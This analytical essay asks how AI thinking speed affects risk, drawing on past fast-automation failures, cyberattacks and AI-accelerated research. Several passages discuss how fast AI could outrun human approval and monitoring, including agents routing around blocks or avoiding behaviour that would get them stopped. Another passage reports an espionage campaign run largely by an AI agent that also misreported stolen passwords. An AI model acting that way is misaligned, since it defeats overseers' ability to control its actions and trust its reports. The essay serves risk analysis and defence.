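Andrew Critch has used slowed-down footage to give people a sense of what this difference in speed would mean. Over about 12 years of explaining the risk of human extinction from AI, Critch found that people usually asked for a story of how it would happen. When Critch gave them one, they thought of a way to prevent that particular scenario and stopped worrying. They often needed several stories before they accepted that there might be a general problem.

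Critch began by saying that AI systems running at ten million times human speed might see people much as people see plants. Critch then played a video of people at a railway station in such slow motion that they look almost like statues. Next, Critch asked the listener to imagine a year in which AI systems all over the world made decisions and took actions ten million times faster than people. The AI systems would experience that year as ten million years, surrounded by nearly motionless humans whose bodies contained useful materials.

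When asked how people had responded, Critch estimated having tried the argument on about 30 people and shown the video to about half of them. All of them seemed more thoughtful after hearing the comparison with plants, and those who watched the video seemed to spend considerably longer coming up with their own ideas about what could go wrong. This is weak evidence that the video persuades people, because Critch judged the reactions personally and doesn't describe choosing at random who saw it. It also doesn't show whether the people who became more worried were right to be.

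The ten million figure is a ratio of clock rates, which greatly overstates how fast AI systems think. One commenter had seen the video described as slowed down 100 times, but calculated from the frame rates that the true figure was about 26. Ultrafast's 89 falls between those two numbers, so if Korba's rate is the right baseline, the footage is a reasonable illustration of the fastest frontier AI service in 2026. It is a poor illustration of a mind ten million times as fast, which would experience one second as almost four months.

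Several commenters doubted that an AI could act faster even if it did think faster. It would still have to use physical processes that take as long as they do now and deal with people who think and react at human speed. One commenter gave the example of a military drone, which would need at least 10,000 times the energy to fly 100 times as fast, because a moving object's energy rises with the square of its speed. An AI that took over existing machines would be limited to the speeds their engineers designed them for. Another commenter argued that anyone who claims speed is a special danger should name at least one attack that people could not carry out but an AI could because of its speed.

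According to the replies, a very fast AI could talk to thousands of people at once while giving each its full attention, and could approach others if some refused. It could also avoid careless mistakes by considering each sentence from several angles before speaking. Talking to many people at once is mostly an advantage of numbers, since a thousand slow copies could hold a thousand conversations just as well. Avoiding mistakes this way does depend on speed, because at 89 times human speed, a two-second pause in a conversation allows almost three minutes of thought.

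Another reply compared the situation to a war in which one side gets only four days a year to think, which is roughly what a hundredfold difference in speed would mean. Careful secrecy would not make up for having so little time. The comparison works if both sides can act as soon as they finish thinking. If the faster side has to spend much of the year waiting for supplies, the slower side can use that time too.

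The objection about physical delays therefore weakens Critch's argument but doesn't refute it, because some harmful plans involve much less waiting than others. The video can't show which plans are the more realistic danger, because it shows only how slow people look, not what the AI has to wait for.

### When the AI has to wait for people

The calculations so far assume that the AI keeps working while people respond. If it has to wait for a person to approve its next action, a slow response delays the AI instead of endangering people. If the reviewer goes home for the night, the AI can't carry out any more of its plan until morning, though it may use the time to improve the plan.

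Suppose an AI has to take 100 actions in order, and each needs an hour of human-equivalent thought. At 89 times human speed, it finishes in about 67 minutes if it needs no approvals. If ten of the actions need an approval that takes half an hour, it takes a little over six hours. If all 100 need one, it takes about 51 hours and spends nearly all of them waiting. Even infinite thinking speed would save only about another hour, as Amdahl's law implies.

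The danger from speed therefore depends largely on how many actions an AI can take without asking for approval. To list the actions that need approval, developers must know in advance which ones are dangerous, and the list can miss harmful combinations of permitted actions. An AI allowed to read files, write programs and send messages within a company might be able to do serious harm with those actions alone. In the example above, if the AI could reach the same result using only unlisted actions, the approval requirement would add no time to the 67 minutes.

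Approval also works only if the reviewer can tell a good request from a bad one. While a person spends 15 minutes considering a request, an AI at 89 times human speed has the equivalent of 22 hours to prepare answers to possible questions. If the reviewer refuses, the AI can almost immediately submit a different version. A reviewer who gives each request 15 seconds can read only about 60 words of it. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) reports that large numbers of alerts, frequent false alarms and time pressure make security analysts less attentive and less consistent. If the same happens to people approving an AI's actions, a developer could keep using its approval procedure long after reviewers had stopped catching most bad requests.

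But more time doesn't always produce better decisions. The review of drivers taking over from automation found that they do better with somewhat more time than they need, but worse with much too much. Drivers may treat a very early warning as a false alarm. Someone who receives many requests for approval well before anything can go wrong could dismiss them in the same way.

Speed also increases the share of a task's time that approvals take up. Suppose a task needs eight hours of thought at human speed and ten approvals of six minutes each. At human speed it takes nine hours, and dropping the approvals would save 11% of the time. At 89 times human speed, the thinking takes about five and a half minutes, but the approvals still take an hour. Dropping them would save 92% of the time and let the developer finish 12 tasks in the time one takes with approvals.

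The owners of a fast AI have the most to gain from removing the physical and human delays that limit what it can do. A developer that wouldn't bother to remove human approvals from a slow AI has a strong reason to remove them from a fast one, especially if a competitor has already done so. One reply to Critch similarly argued that if relying on people slows an AI down, AI systems that can avoid people have an advantage, and so do people who delegate more of their decisions to AI.

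Not all developers will give in to this pressure. A bank may keep a person in charge of large transfers because one mistake would cost more than years of waiting, and a company that is liable for its AI's actions has a similar reason to be careful. The pressure is greatest where each action seems harmless and waiting obviously slows the work, as in programming and research. People are also likely to relax the rules gradually, after many approvals in a row prove unnecessary.

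Under OpenAI's targets, a model's activity may continue for up to 30 minutes after a serious alert while staff check whether the alert is false. If they haven't established that it is false by then, they are supposed to pause the activity. This default protects people only if staff or an automated system carries out the pause, and in the September incident the automatic stop failed.

Requiring the operator's approval also gives no protection when the operator wants the harm. A criminal who uses an AI to break into other people's computers will approve each step or tell the AI not to ask. The victims then have to detect the attack, understand it, decide what to do and act, and they can't make the AI wait while they do.

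## What past failures of high-speed automation show

In share trading, computer networks and air defence, people have already let machines make some decisions much faster than anyone can supervise. Each of these machines could do only one kind of task, and none was an AI in today's sense. But when they failed, investigators could often reconstruct what happened to the minute or even the second, including what the people in charge were doing.

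### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of large American companies fell about 900 points in less than five minutes, then regained most of the loss in the next 15. *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (Golub, Keane and Poon, 2012) summarises the competing explanations. In a joint report, the two US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, blamed a mutual fund's automatic selling program. At 2:32 p.m. the program began to sell $4.1 billion of E-minis, futures contracts whose price follows the S&P 500 share index. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, then passed contracts rapidly back and forth, which the regulators called "hot potato" trading.

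The price of E-minis dropped 12.75 points, or a little over 1%, in about half a second. At 2:45:28, the exchange's software automatically stopped trading for five seconds. In the three minutes after trading resumed, the price rose 40 points. Duffy (2010) described these events to the US Senate on behalf of CME Group, which runs the exchange.

Many investors leave standing orders to sell if a price falls to a certain level. When a fall triggers some of these orders, the extra selling can push the price down far enough to trigger more. The exchange's software pauses trading when this chain reaction would carry the price too far.

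A person can read about 20 words in five seconds, so it is unlikely that anyone used the pause to work out what was wrong. The pause probably helped by interrupting the chain and giving buyers' programs time to place orders. CME Group points out that share prices, which had no such pause, kept falling after the futures had stopped. That difference makes its account plausible, although the company has an interest in praising its own software and we can't tell from a single afternoon whether the futures would have recovered anyway.

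Anyone watching a screen could see the index falling, but there was also bad news from Greece that day, so the fall alone did not show that anything had malfunctioned. Nobody could have determined the cause in five minutes, since experts with complete records and plenty of time have disagreed about it. The market-data company Nanex found that the mutual fund's program did most of its selling after prices had reached their lowest point, and instead blamed delayed price feeds and floods of quotes. *The Flash Crash*, a study of the trading records, concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash, because they traded in the same way as on the three days before it.

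The damage was mostly reversible. The regulators counted more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% away from the shares' value moments earlier, and the exchanges later cancelled them.

### Price swings that last a second

Individual shares have much smaller and faster crashes. In a 2013 study, Neil Johnson and colleagues analysed 18,520 of them between 2006 and 2011, an average of at least a dozen per trading day. In each, the price moved more than 0.8% within 1.5 seconds, in at least ten steps in the same direction. Nobody could have intervened during one. They argued that trading had changed abruptly from a phase in which people and machines interacted to one with only machines and frequent extreme events. They suggested that interactions between trading programs, or some other feedback loop, might cause the swings.

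Their critics agree that the swings are too fast for people but dispute the cause. Golub and colleagues examined 5,140 of them from four unusually volatile months and found that they lasted 413 milliseconds on average. In one, Goldman Sachs shares fell 1.6% in under 400 milliseconds over 58 trades, then immediately returned to their earlier price. The researchers traced 68% of the swings to intermarket sweep orders, which let a trader buy or sell on one exchange without searching the others for a better price. US rules protected only the best price on each exchange, so a large order could trade at worse and worse prices on one exchange while better ones were available elsewhere.

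Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025), in *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, conclude instead that a brief shortage of orders usually causes these swings, and that it doesn't matter whether people or programs cancelled the missing orders. Among 100 heavily traded shares in each year, they found 526 swings in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021, or about one per share every 48 trading days and every 17, respectively. About a third of the 2021 swings came on a single day, nearly all of them in American Airlines shares. Most swings happened just after the main trading session opened or just after it closed, when few orders are waiting, and the largest price jumps tended to involve fewer shares. They didn't have complete records of waiting orders, so they don't rule out other causes.

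Even if the critics are right that fast trading programs don't cause most of these swings, people still can't respond to them in time. Most of the swings do little harm, but one in March 2012 ruined the stock-market debut of BATS, a stock exchange operator. Its shares fell from $15.25 to a fraction of a cent within 1.5 seconds, and the company withdrew them from trading the same day.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

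The trading firm Knight Capital had much longer to respond on 1 August 2012, but still lost more than $460 million. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the trouble began with a software update a few days earlier. A technician copied new code to only seven of the eight servers that sent Knight's orders to the exchanges. The eighth still contained a program called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the update reused the switch that had once turned it on. Power Peg split each large order into small ones and sent them out until it had filled the large order. In 2005, however, Knight had moved the part of the code that counted the filled shares and never retested the program. If anything switched Power Peg on, it would keep sending orders indefinitely.

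The first warning came at 8:01 a.m., when Knight's system began emailing a group of staff about an error it labelled "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of these emails before the market opened at 9:30. Nobody acted on them, because Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived. Staff had almost an hour and a half in which they could have found the fault before it cost Knight any money.

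When the market opened, the eighth server began turning 212 customer orders into millions. Over the next 45 minutes or so, Knight made more than four million trades, about 1,500 a second. It ended up owning $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and owing $3.15 billion of shares it had sold but didn't own.

Senior staff noticed the unwanted shares piling up as soon as the market opened, but finding the cause took time. The shares appeared in an account that also held positions from other sources, and the monitoring tool became slow and inaccurate under the volume of trades. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, so its technicians looked for the problem while the system went on trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which set off Power Peg on those servers too.

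Knight had given the account a limit of $2 million. If the unwanted positions built up at a steady rate, they passed that limit in less than a second. But no software enforced the limit, and the monitoring screen didn't display it, so staff could notice the breach only if they already knew the limit. If Knight's system had stopped at $2 million and the loss had stayed in proportion to the positions, the mistake would have cost about $140,000.

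Knight had also had an earlier warning. In October 2011, one of its trading desks accidentally used test data to quote prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm fixed that system without asking whether others needed similar controls. Its compliance staff had also concluded that Knight satisfied a new SEC rule requiring brokers to control this kind of risk. Knight later paid $12 million to settle the first case the SEC brought under that rule, without admitting or denying most of the findings.

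### The Slammer worm

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine without anyone's help. In *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) reconstructed how one worm, Slammer, spread. It appeared shortly before 05:30 UTC (just after midnight in New York) on Saturday 25 January 2003. At first the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds. Within ten minutes the worm had infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines.

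Moore and colleagues estimate that the worm infected at least 75,000 machines. If the doubling had never slowed, it would have gone from one machine to 75,000 in about two minutes and 18 seconds. A network operator who noticed it at 1,000 machines, about 85 seconds after it started, would have had 53 seconds before it reached 75,000, far less time than a security analyst needs to investigate one serious alert. The real worm must have slowed down as its copies competed for network capacity and more of the machines they tried were already infected, but not by enough to help the operator.

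Slammer spread nearly 100 times faster than Code Red, a worm from 2001, because its copies didn't have to wait for replies. Each one sent itself to new addresses as fast as its machine and network connection allowed. Slammer did no planning, so it is better evidence about the speed of copying than about the speed of thought. It does show how much faster a process can become when its designer removes a delay that, under Amdahl's law, would have limited its overall speed.

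In a later article, *Inside the Slammer Worm*, Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) judged that human response had been ineffective. People's best opportunity had come six months earlier, when Microsoft released a patch for the flaw that Slammer exploited. The worm did its damage by flooding networks and disabling database servers, and it carried no instructions to harm the machines it infected. Nicholas Weaver, one of the researchers, said in SDSC's announcement that a slightly larger version could have erased those machines' hard drives. Princeton CITP's *Spread of the Slammer/Sapphire Worm* concluded that only a widespread automatic shutdown procedure had any chance of stopping a worm like this.

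### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Late on 22 March 2003, in the first days of the Iraq war, a US Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710*, the battery had misidentified the jet as an Iraqi anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The operators therefore believed they were the target.

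The operators had less than a minute to decide whether to fire, FlightGlobal reports. They were newly trained, and their battery had fired at an Iraqi ballistic missile the day before. The battery was running in what the military calls autonomous mode because some of its communications equipment had not yet reached the region. The operators made the decision to fire themselves, but they had little information beyond what their own system gave them.

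Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that the shootdown had no single cause. Investigators suspected that the device meant to identify the Tornado as friendly had lost power, although it seemed to the crew to be working normally. FlightGlobal (2004) lists other factors from the British inquiry, including the Patriot system's criteria for classifying targets, the rules for opening fire and the operators' training. The American inquiry found that the operators had followed existing procedures, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

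People therefore had their best chance to prevent the accident before the jet took off, when they wrote the rules and decided to run the battery without its full communications. Once the system had misclassified the jet, asking a person to approve the shot gave little protection, because the operators couldn't check the classification in time, and waiting might have killed them if the classification was right.

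Within days of the Tornado shootdown, the pilot of an American F-16 fired at a Patriot radar that had locked on to the aircraft, and on 2 April a Patriot missile shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. The speed of missiles and aircraft set the deadline in all these cases, so the incidents are evidence about people deciding under time pressure, and only indirectly about machines that think quickly.

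### How the failures ended

| Case | First sign a person could have seen | Time left after that sign | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flash crash | The index falling unusually fast | Under 5 minutes | An automatic pause, at least in futures |
| One-second price swings | The first price steps | Under 1.5 seconds | The order was complete, or reached a price limit |
| Knight Capital | The emails from 8:01 a.m. | 89 minutes before the first loss, then 45 minutes of trading | Staff stopped the orders |
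| Slammer | A surge in network traffic | A few minutes | The worm ran short of new machines to infect |
| Tornado | The Patriot system's false classification | Under a minute | The missile hit the jet |

Only Knight's staff ended one of these failures themselves, and they had by far the most time to respond. In the other cases, people would have had a few minutes at most to detect the problem, understand it and decide what to do. Better alarms would have helped little, because even an operator who noticed the failure immediately would not have had time to find out what was wrong.

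Knight had enough time to intervene but wasted it. Its staff knew something was wrong well before they stopped it, as did staff in OpenAI's containment failure of September 2026.

These cases became famous because they went badly, so they can't show how often fast automation fails. Trading programs handle enormous numbers of orders every day, most without trouble.

### Which lessons apply to general-purpose agents

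Knight's $2 million limit probably offers the clearest lesson for developers of AI agents. A limit that is only written in a document, or that someone has to remember while watching a screen, won't stop a system that can exceed it in a second. Developers can make an agent shut down automatically when it exceeds a limit on spending, file deletions or network connections. Knight's attempted fix is also a reason to stop a malfunctioning system before trying to repair it, particularly when nobody yet understands the fault.

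The operators in the Patriot shootings could say no, but nearly everything they knew about the target came from the system whose judgement they were supposed to check. Developers that rely on people to approve an AI agent's actions face a similar problem, because the person approving often relies on the agent's own explanation of what it is doing. If that explanation is wrong, requiring human approval may change very little.

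The lesson of the trading pause is harder to apply to AI agents. CME's software monitored for one well-understood danger, a price moving too far too fast, and could stop all trading in the contract. No single number shows when an agent that writes software, sends messages and manages files is doing harm. Limits on particular actions will catch some failures, but not harmful combinations of permitted actions.

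The older systems also did not try to get around whatever was stopping them. Slammer always attacked the same flaw in the same way, so network operators could block it by filtering one type of traffic. Power Peg repeated the same mistake four million times, and a simple check for duplicate orders would have caught it. A capable agent that is blocked can look for another way to proceed, even when it is only trying to finish its assigned task. If it has an aim its operators would reject, it might also avoid behaviour that would get it stopped.

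But general-purpose agents are much slower than these systems. An average price swing lasts 413 milliseconds, in which time a model on OpenAI's Ultrafast service writes about 310 tokens and a model on ordinary service writes about 19. An agent that had to reason about each trade would barely have started when the swing ended. If an agent's plan took many steps of reasoning, people would usually have minutes or hours to respond, which is closer to Knight's situation than to Slammer's.

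An agent can also write a simple, fast program to act for it. Slammer's code was 376 bytes long, about the length of three or four sentences. An agent might spend hours designing something similar, and people could stop it during those hours if they noticed. Once the agent released the program, the harm would spread at the program's speed, and stopping the agent would no longer help.

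## Which risks grow most with speed

Extra speed makes some dangers much worse and barely affects others. An agent that releases a fast computer worm can do its harm before people understand it, but an agent that needs a factory still has to wait for builders. Three tests help tell these dangers apart.

Speed increases a risk more when computation makes up more of the harmful plan. Ultrafast runs at 89 times human speed, measured against clipped inner speech. At that speed, an AI would finish a plan about 16 times sooner than a person if thinking would take up 95% of the person's time, but would save only about 5% of the time if thinking would take up 5%.

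How much a risk grows with speed also depends on whether a person is the slowest part of the defence. If the defence has to wait for somebody to read, decide or travel, a faster attacker gets more done in the meantime. An automatic limit can stop a fast system as easily as a slow one, provided it checks for the right thing.

The last factor is whether anyone can undo the harm. Exchanges cancelled thousands of trades after the flash crash, but nothing could reverse the deaths of the Tornado's crew. Repairable damage can still be expensive, but acting too late matters most when the damage is permanent.

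### Cyberattack

A computer attack is mostly computation. The attacker finds a flaw in a program, works out how to exploit it and sends the result over a network, without having to build or ship anything physical.

Intruders were already fast in 2025. The security company CrowdStrike (2026) measures *breakout time*, the time from an intruder's first access to the first move onto another system. Among criminal groups it averaged 29 minutes, and the fastest took 27 seconds. CrowdStrike reports that intruders were 65% faster than in 2024, which implies an earlier average of about 48 minutes. An analyst who opens an alert immediately and investigates it in 10 to 20 minutes can still stop the average intruder from spreading, but not if the alert waits two hours in a queue. No analyst can work fast enough to stop an intruder who spreads in 27 seconds.

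Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, found an even larger change. Some criminal groups specialise in breaking into networks and then hand the access to another group, which locks the data and demands a ransom. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that the median time before the hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The time fell because the first group now often installs the second group's tools during the break-in, which removes the wait and has little to do with faster thinking. Slammer also became fast by not waiting for replies.

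Fixes are slow by comparison. Kutscher estimates that attackers start using a flaw, on average, seven days before its maker releases a fix. Installing fixes sooner can't prevent attacks that happen before the fix exists.

These figures mostly describe human attackers using ordinary tools. Mandiant saw some malicious programs query AI models while running, but it does not regard 2025 as the year when AI directly caused breaches. It attributes the vast majority of successful intrusions to human and organisational failures. So defenders had very little time even before fast AI models became common.

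Speed doesn't help every attacker. In espionage cases, the median intruder went undetected for 122 days. A spy who wants to read a company's email for a year has good reason to move slowly, because sudden activity attracts attention.

Companies can reverse some of this harm by restoring damaged files from backups. But they can't take back stolen secrets, and ransomware groups increasingly destroy the backups too.

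### The PHP emergency

In October 2026 two flaws in PHP, a programming language behind about 70% of websites, tested how quickly defenders can respond when AI finds one. The flaws, together called PHP2Shell, let an attacker run programs on a web server without a password. *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that researchers had found several worrying bugs in PHP in 2024, but they went unfixed because nobody could exploit them. In 2026 the security firm Calif used AI to develop working exploits. It told the PHP Foundation, which maintains the language, and they spent months getting fixes to the largest web hosts before the public release on 21 October.

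During those months, the defence relied partly on nobody else finding the flaws. Mowshowitz (2026), in *The Hackening*, quotes Dan Lorenc, whose company helped to test the fixes. On the Friday before the release, Lorenc's team learned only that something was coming up in PHP. That night it used a frontier model and a very short prompt to find the same problem. Knowing where to look must have made the search much easier, but the bug had been in PHP for 14 years.

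Attackers had apparently found the vulnerability too. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first exploitation attempts to 17 October, four days before the fixes. Then secrecy broke down more than six hours before the planned release. Some websites went offline or stopped accepting posts while they waited for it.

Attackers made many attempts, but few are known to have worked. By the morning of 26 October, one laboratory had recorded more than 50,000 attempts from over 600 addresses in 70 countries, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. The busiest hour until then, with more than 5,100 attempts, came that morning. As of that afternoon, there were no public reports of a successful attack on a real organisation, and no sign of mass exploitation. The confirmed successes were on honeypots, decoy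 servers that researchers leave open to attack. One researcher recorded 35 of them on servers he had deliberately set up to make the attack easier. Another security company had linked a break-in at a European government agency to the flaws, but withdrew the claim.

*5 Latest Updates On PHP2Shell Exploitation* (Alspach, 2026) reports that the US cybersecurity agency confirmed on 26 October that attackers were exploiting both flaws. On 28 October, *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) reported that hackers linked to China had compromised 24 firewalls in an operation against targets in four countries. The breach was serious, but only a tiny part of what people had feared.

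Security experts were still arguing about the response in December, when Irei (2026) asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether it had been an overreaction. The low number of known victims can't settle this, because the response may have kept that number low. Whittaker credits both the months of coordination and luck, since the flaws were hard to exploit. They may become easier to exploit, as SC Media UK mentions a security firm that says its unreleased exploit works on servers with ordinary settings.

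The emergency is mixed evidence about speed. Copies can divide the search for unknown flaws among themselves, as with the 1,000 unrelated files, so more copies help at least as much as faster ones. Once somebody publishes a fix, though, attackers can compare the old code with the new and see where the flaw was. They then have one target and a series of steps that build on one another, and speed helps most with that kind of work. The US agency gave affected government bodies three days to protect themselves, which is about three working years of thinking at 89 times human speed. But no mass exploitation followed, even though attackers had five days between the fix and 26 October and capable AI models were widely available. Some steps in exploiting a flaw evidently take more than fast thinking.

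AI also sped up the defence. The Internet Archive, which preserves old websites, went offline and used Claude to write fixes for its older versions of PHP. Its staff then used other AI models to simulate attacks and had the site running again within a day. Few organisations can do that. Alspach quotes a consultant who expects small and medium-sized businesses without a security budget to suffer most, since large organisations have the staff to install fixes immediately. For many of the servers still at risk, the longest delay is therefore the wait for someone to hear about the problem or find time to deal with it.

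### A spying campaign run mostly by AI

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, for espionage. The hackers targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a few. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six decision points per campaign. At its busiest, the operation made thousands of requests, often several per second.

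Several requests per second is faster than any human hacker could work, but that rate measures total throughput. Thirty slow copies, each attacking a different organisation, could together produce the same rate. So the figure doesn't show that the AI completed any one break-in faster than a skilled person would have.

If the shares of work were also shares of time, Amdahl's law would limit the speedup from a faster AI to between five and ten times, because the hackers would still have to do their 10 to 20%. They also had to check the AI's results, since it sometimes claimed to have passwords that didn't work. A more reliable AI might have let them skip some of those checks, which would have raised the limit.

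Anthropic took about ten days to work out the full extent of the campaign, closing accounts as it identified them. It could do this because the hackers were using its service. If a group ran an open model on its own chips, no company could intervene in this way.

### AI research

Faster AI research does no direct harm, but it can leave companies and governments less time to prepare for more capable systems. It would also speed up every other danger, because it could produce faster AI.

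Ryan Greenblatt and Eli Lifland's SlowCorp thought experiment, published by AI Futures Project, compares three imaginary AI companies. Each has the same total computing, equal to 10 million H100 chips running for a year.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | Nobody above today's median | Similar to a frontier AI company | All world-class |

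NormalCorp resembles a frontier AI company in the near future. AutomatedCorp represents the same company after AI has taken over the research. It runs 200,000 AI copies, each working 50 times as fast as a person. The factor of 50 includes a threefold gain from working day and night.

Greenblatt expects most people to agree that SlowCorp would achieve far less than NormalCorp. SlowCorp's staff would have a week to choose experiments, write the code, understand the results and try again. He guesses that NormalCorp would match SlowCorp's total progress in at most a tenth of a year, or about five weeks. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is a similar change in the same direction, so it should also speed up progress at least tenfold, and his best guess is 20-fold. Anyone who thinks that SlowCorp would be hopeless but that automation would hardly help has to explain why extra researcher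 time stops being valuable at about the amount companies have now.

The estimate of 20-fold progress already allows for heavy losses. Because of the parallelization penalty, Greenblatt counts 50 times the staff as only about a threefold gain. If labour were all that mattered, running that staff 50 times faster would bring the total to about 160-fold. The estimate therefore implies that limited computing power removes about seven-eighths of the gain, and more once the better staff are counted.

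The two steps may still differ. People need days just to get started, so a one-week limit may make SlowCorp look worse than it should. Adding labour without adding computing may also be like giving a farmer 100 times more water for the same land. The crop would fail with a hundredth of the water, but it wouldn't grow 100 times larger with 100 times more. Greenblatt replies that AI researchers have already coped with such changes in the balance between labour and computing, since the computing available for research grew more than ten-millionfold in the 12 years or so up to 2025.

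But that growth was gradual, and researchers changed their methods along the way. SlowCorp has to use methods designed for companies with far more researcher time. If AI companies had always been this short of labour, they would probably have learned to train models in short, highly parallel runs and to automate more of their testing. A SlowCorp with those methods would do better, which weakens the case for a 20-fold gain. On the other hand, AutomatedCorp would have up to 50 years of working time to adapt its own methods.

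Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) asked five current and former researchers at leading AI companies to imagine a similar scenario. In it, 30 copies replace each employee, with the same skills but thinking 30 times as fast, which gives 900 times the labour, while computing power keeps growing at its recent rate. The researchers estimated the overall pace of AI progress as follows.

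| Researcher | Estimate | Implied acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 years of progress in 2, and 30 years in 10 | 1.5 to 3 times |
| 2 | 5 years in 18 months | 3.3 times |
| 3 | 60 years in 3 | 20 times |
| 4 | 3 years in about 4 months, but 10 years in 3 or 4 | 10 times at first, then about 3 |
| 5 | 3 years in 1, and 10 years in 1 or 2 | 3 times at first, then 5 to 10 |

Most of them thought that waiting for experiments to run would be the main limit. One said that experiments were already queuing for computing power. Amdahl's law shows how much the overall gain in research speed depends on this waiting. If thinking became 30 times as fast and the waiting stayed the same, a threefold overall gain would imply that waiting takes up about 31% of research time today, while a 20-fold gain would imply about 2%. Those figures would rise only to 33% and 5% if the extra copies were counted in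 full, making thinking 900 times as fast.

The researchers also disagreed about how far better thinking could reduce the need for experiments. One estimated that avoiding every bug would make experiments only 5% faster, while two others estimated up to five times faster. Small experiments have more room for improvement than large ones, because most of the work is writing the code. But some techniques fail in small models and work in large ones, so a company that ran only small experiments would miss them.

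Five people is a very small sample, and the interviewers found them through their own contacts. Forethought thinks their views best represent researchers who expect fairly rapid progress. The interviews also date from March 2024, before any of the five could have worked with today's agents, which can do much more research.

Even the lower estimates would leave institutions much less time. At 20 times the present pace, what is now a year of progress would take about 18 days. California's 15-day deadline for reporting a safety incident would then cover about ten months of progress. New York's law on frontier AI will take effect about nine months after the governor signed it. In nine months at that pace, the technology would advance as much as it now does in 15 years. At three times the present pace, it would still advance by a little over two years.

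The 20-fold figure covers only better algorithms. AI progress also comes from adding chips, which take time to manufacture, so AI Futures Project expects a smaller overall speedup. It estimates that if automation sped up algorithmic progress more than 20-fold, AI would probably advance at least as much in one year as it would in three years at the ordinary pace.

Early mistakes in this race are often reversible, because a developer can delete a dangerous new model or keep it private. A method is harder to take back once researchers or rival companies have learned about it. Outsiders may also not know how fast a company's internal research is going until the company announces a product.

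### Military escalation

The Patriot crews had less than a minute to decide because missiles fly fast. If AI systems also took over more of the decisions, both sides in a crisis could make many moves before either government had discussed the first one.

Suppose two countries let AI systems direct their drones, radar jamming and cyberattacks near a disputed border. One system takes a drone's change of course as preparation for an attack and jams its signal. The other takes the jamming as the start of an attack and disables the radar station responsible. Within a minute, each side has damaged something the other considers important, although no leader chose to fight and each move might look reasonable as a response to the last.

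Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes about autonomous weapons, calls this possibility a "flash war", after the flash crash. A flash war could be worse than the crash, because CME ran the market and its software could stop trading, but nobody can order both sides in a war to pause. In a 2020 wargame by the research organisation RAND, the speed of autonomous systems led to unintended escalation. A wargame shows only what its players did in an imagined conflict, though, and no real war has started this way.

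Having time to think has changed leaders' decisions. When President Kennedy learned in October 1962 that the Soviet Union was putting nuclear missiles in Cuba, several of his advisers at first favoured air strikes. They argued for six days before he announced a naval blockade instead. An AI running at 89 times human speed could fit about a year and a half of continuous thought into those six days. An automated system that had to answer each hostile move within seconds would have left Kennedy and his advisers no time to debate.

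The danger of war escalating at machine speed is greatest in computer attacks, jamming and missile defence, where the weapons act within seconds. Sceptics have good reasons to doubt that wars will generally escalate this fast, because ships, troops and aircraft move no faster when software runs faster. Even an intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive.

Governments also want to control their own forces. A threat is useful in bargaining only if the side making it can hold back, so leaders have little reason to buy weapons that might start a war on their own. In 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that people should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. But this motive may be weaker among lower-ranking commanders. A commander who expects the enemy's automated defences to react in a second will want defences that are just as fast, and each such decision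 can seem purely defensive.

Faster AI could also give leaders more time. If analysts need 15 minutes to establish that a missile warning is false, and an AI can do it reliably in two, leaders gain 13 minutes of the half hour before a missile would land. This benefit depends on the AI being reliable, and a leader who can't check its conclusion is in much the same position as the Patriot operators.

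### Persuasion

The pace at which people read and reply limits how much speed can add to persuasion in conversation. GPT-6 Astra can write a 2,000-word argument in about a minute on ordinary service and in under four seconds on Ultrafast. The person it is trying to persuade needs more than eight minutes to read it, and longer to reply. Since they can start reading before the AI has finished, they would barely notice the difference.

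For mass persuasion, the number of AI copies matters much more than their speed. To hold a million 20-minute conversations a day, an organisation needs about 14,000 going at any moment. Doubling the number of copies could double the audience, if enough people were willing to listen. Persuading one person seldom depends on the result of persuading another, so the work is easy to divide among copies.

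Speed is of some use for spreading false news while events are unfolding. A fast AI could publish a detailed false account of an explosion within seconds, before journalists had confirmed that there was one. But a slower model could do it within a few minutes, which would usually still be before journalists had confirmed anything.

Much of the harm is reversible because people can change their minds again. The main exceptions are decisions that stand even when people do so, such as an election result or a payment to a fraudster.

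### Biological weapons

Making a biological weapon takes laboratory work, and living things grow at their own pace. An attacker also has to obtain equipment and materials, learn to handle them and repeat failed steps. If a project needed 500 hours of planning and 2,000 hours of laboratory work, an AI adviser that did the planning at 89 times human speed would cut the total from 2,500 hours to about 2,006. A faster adviser could save at most another six hours.

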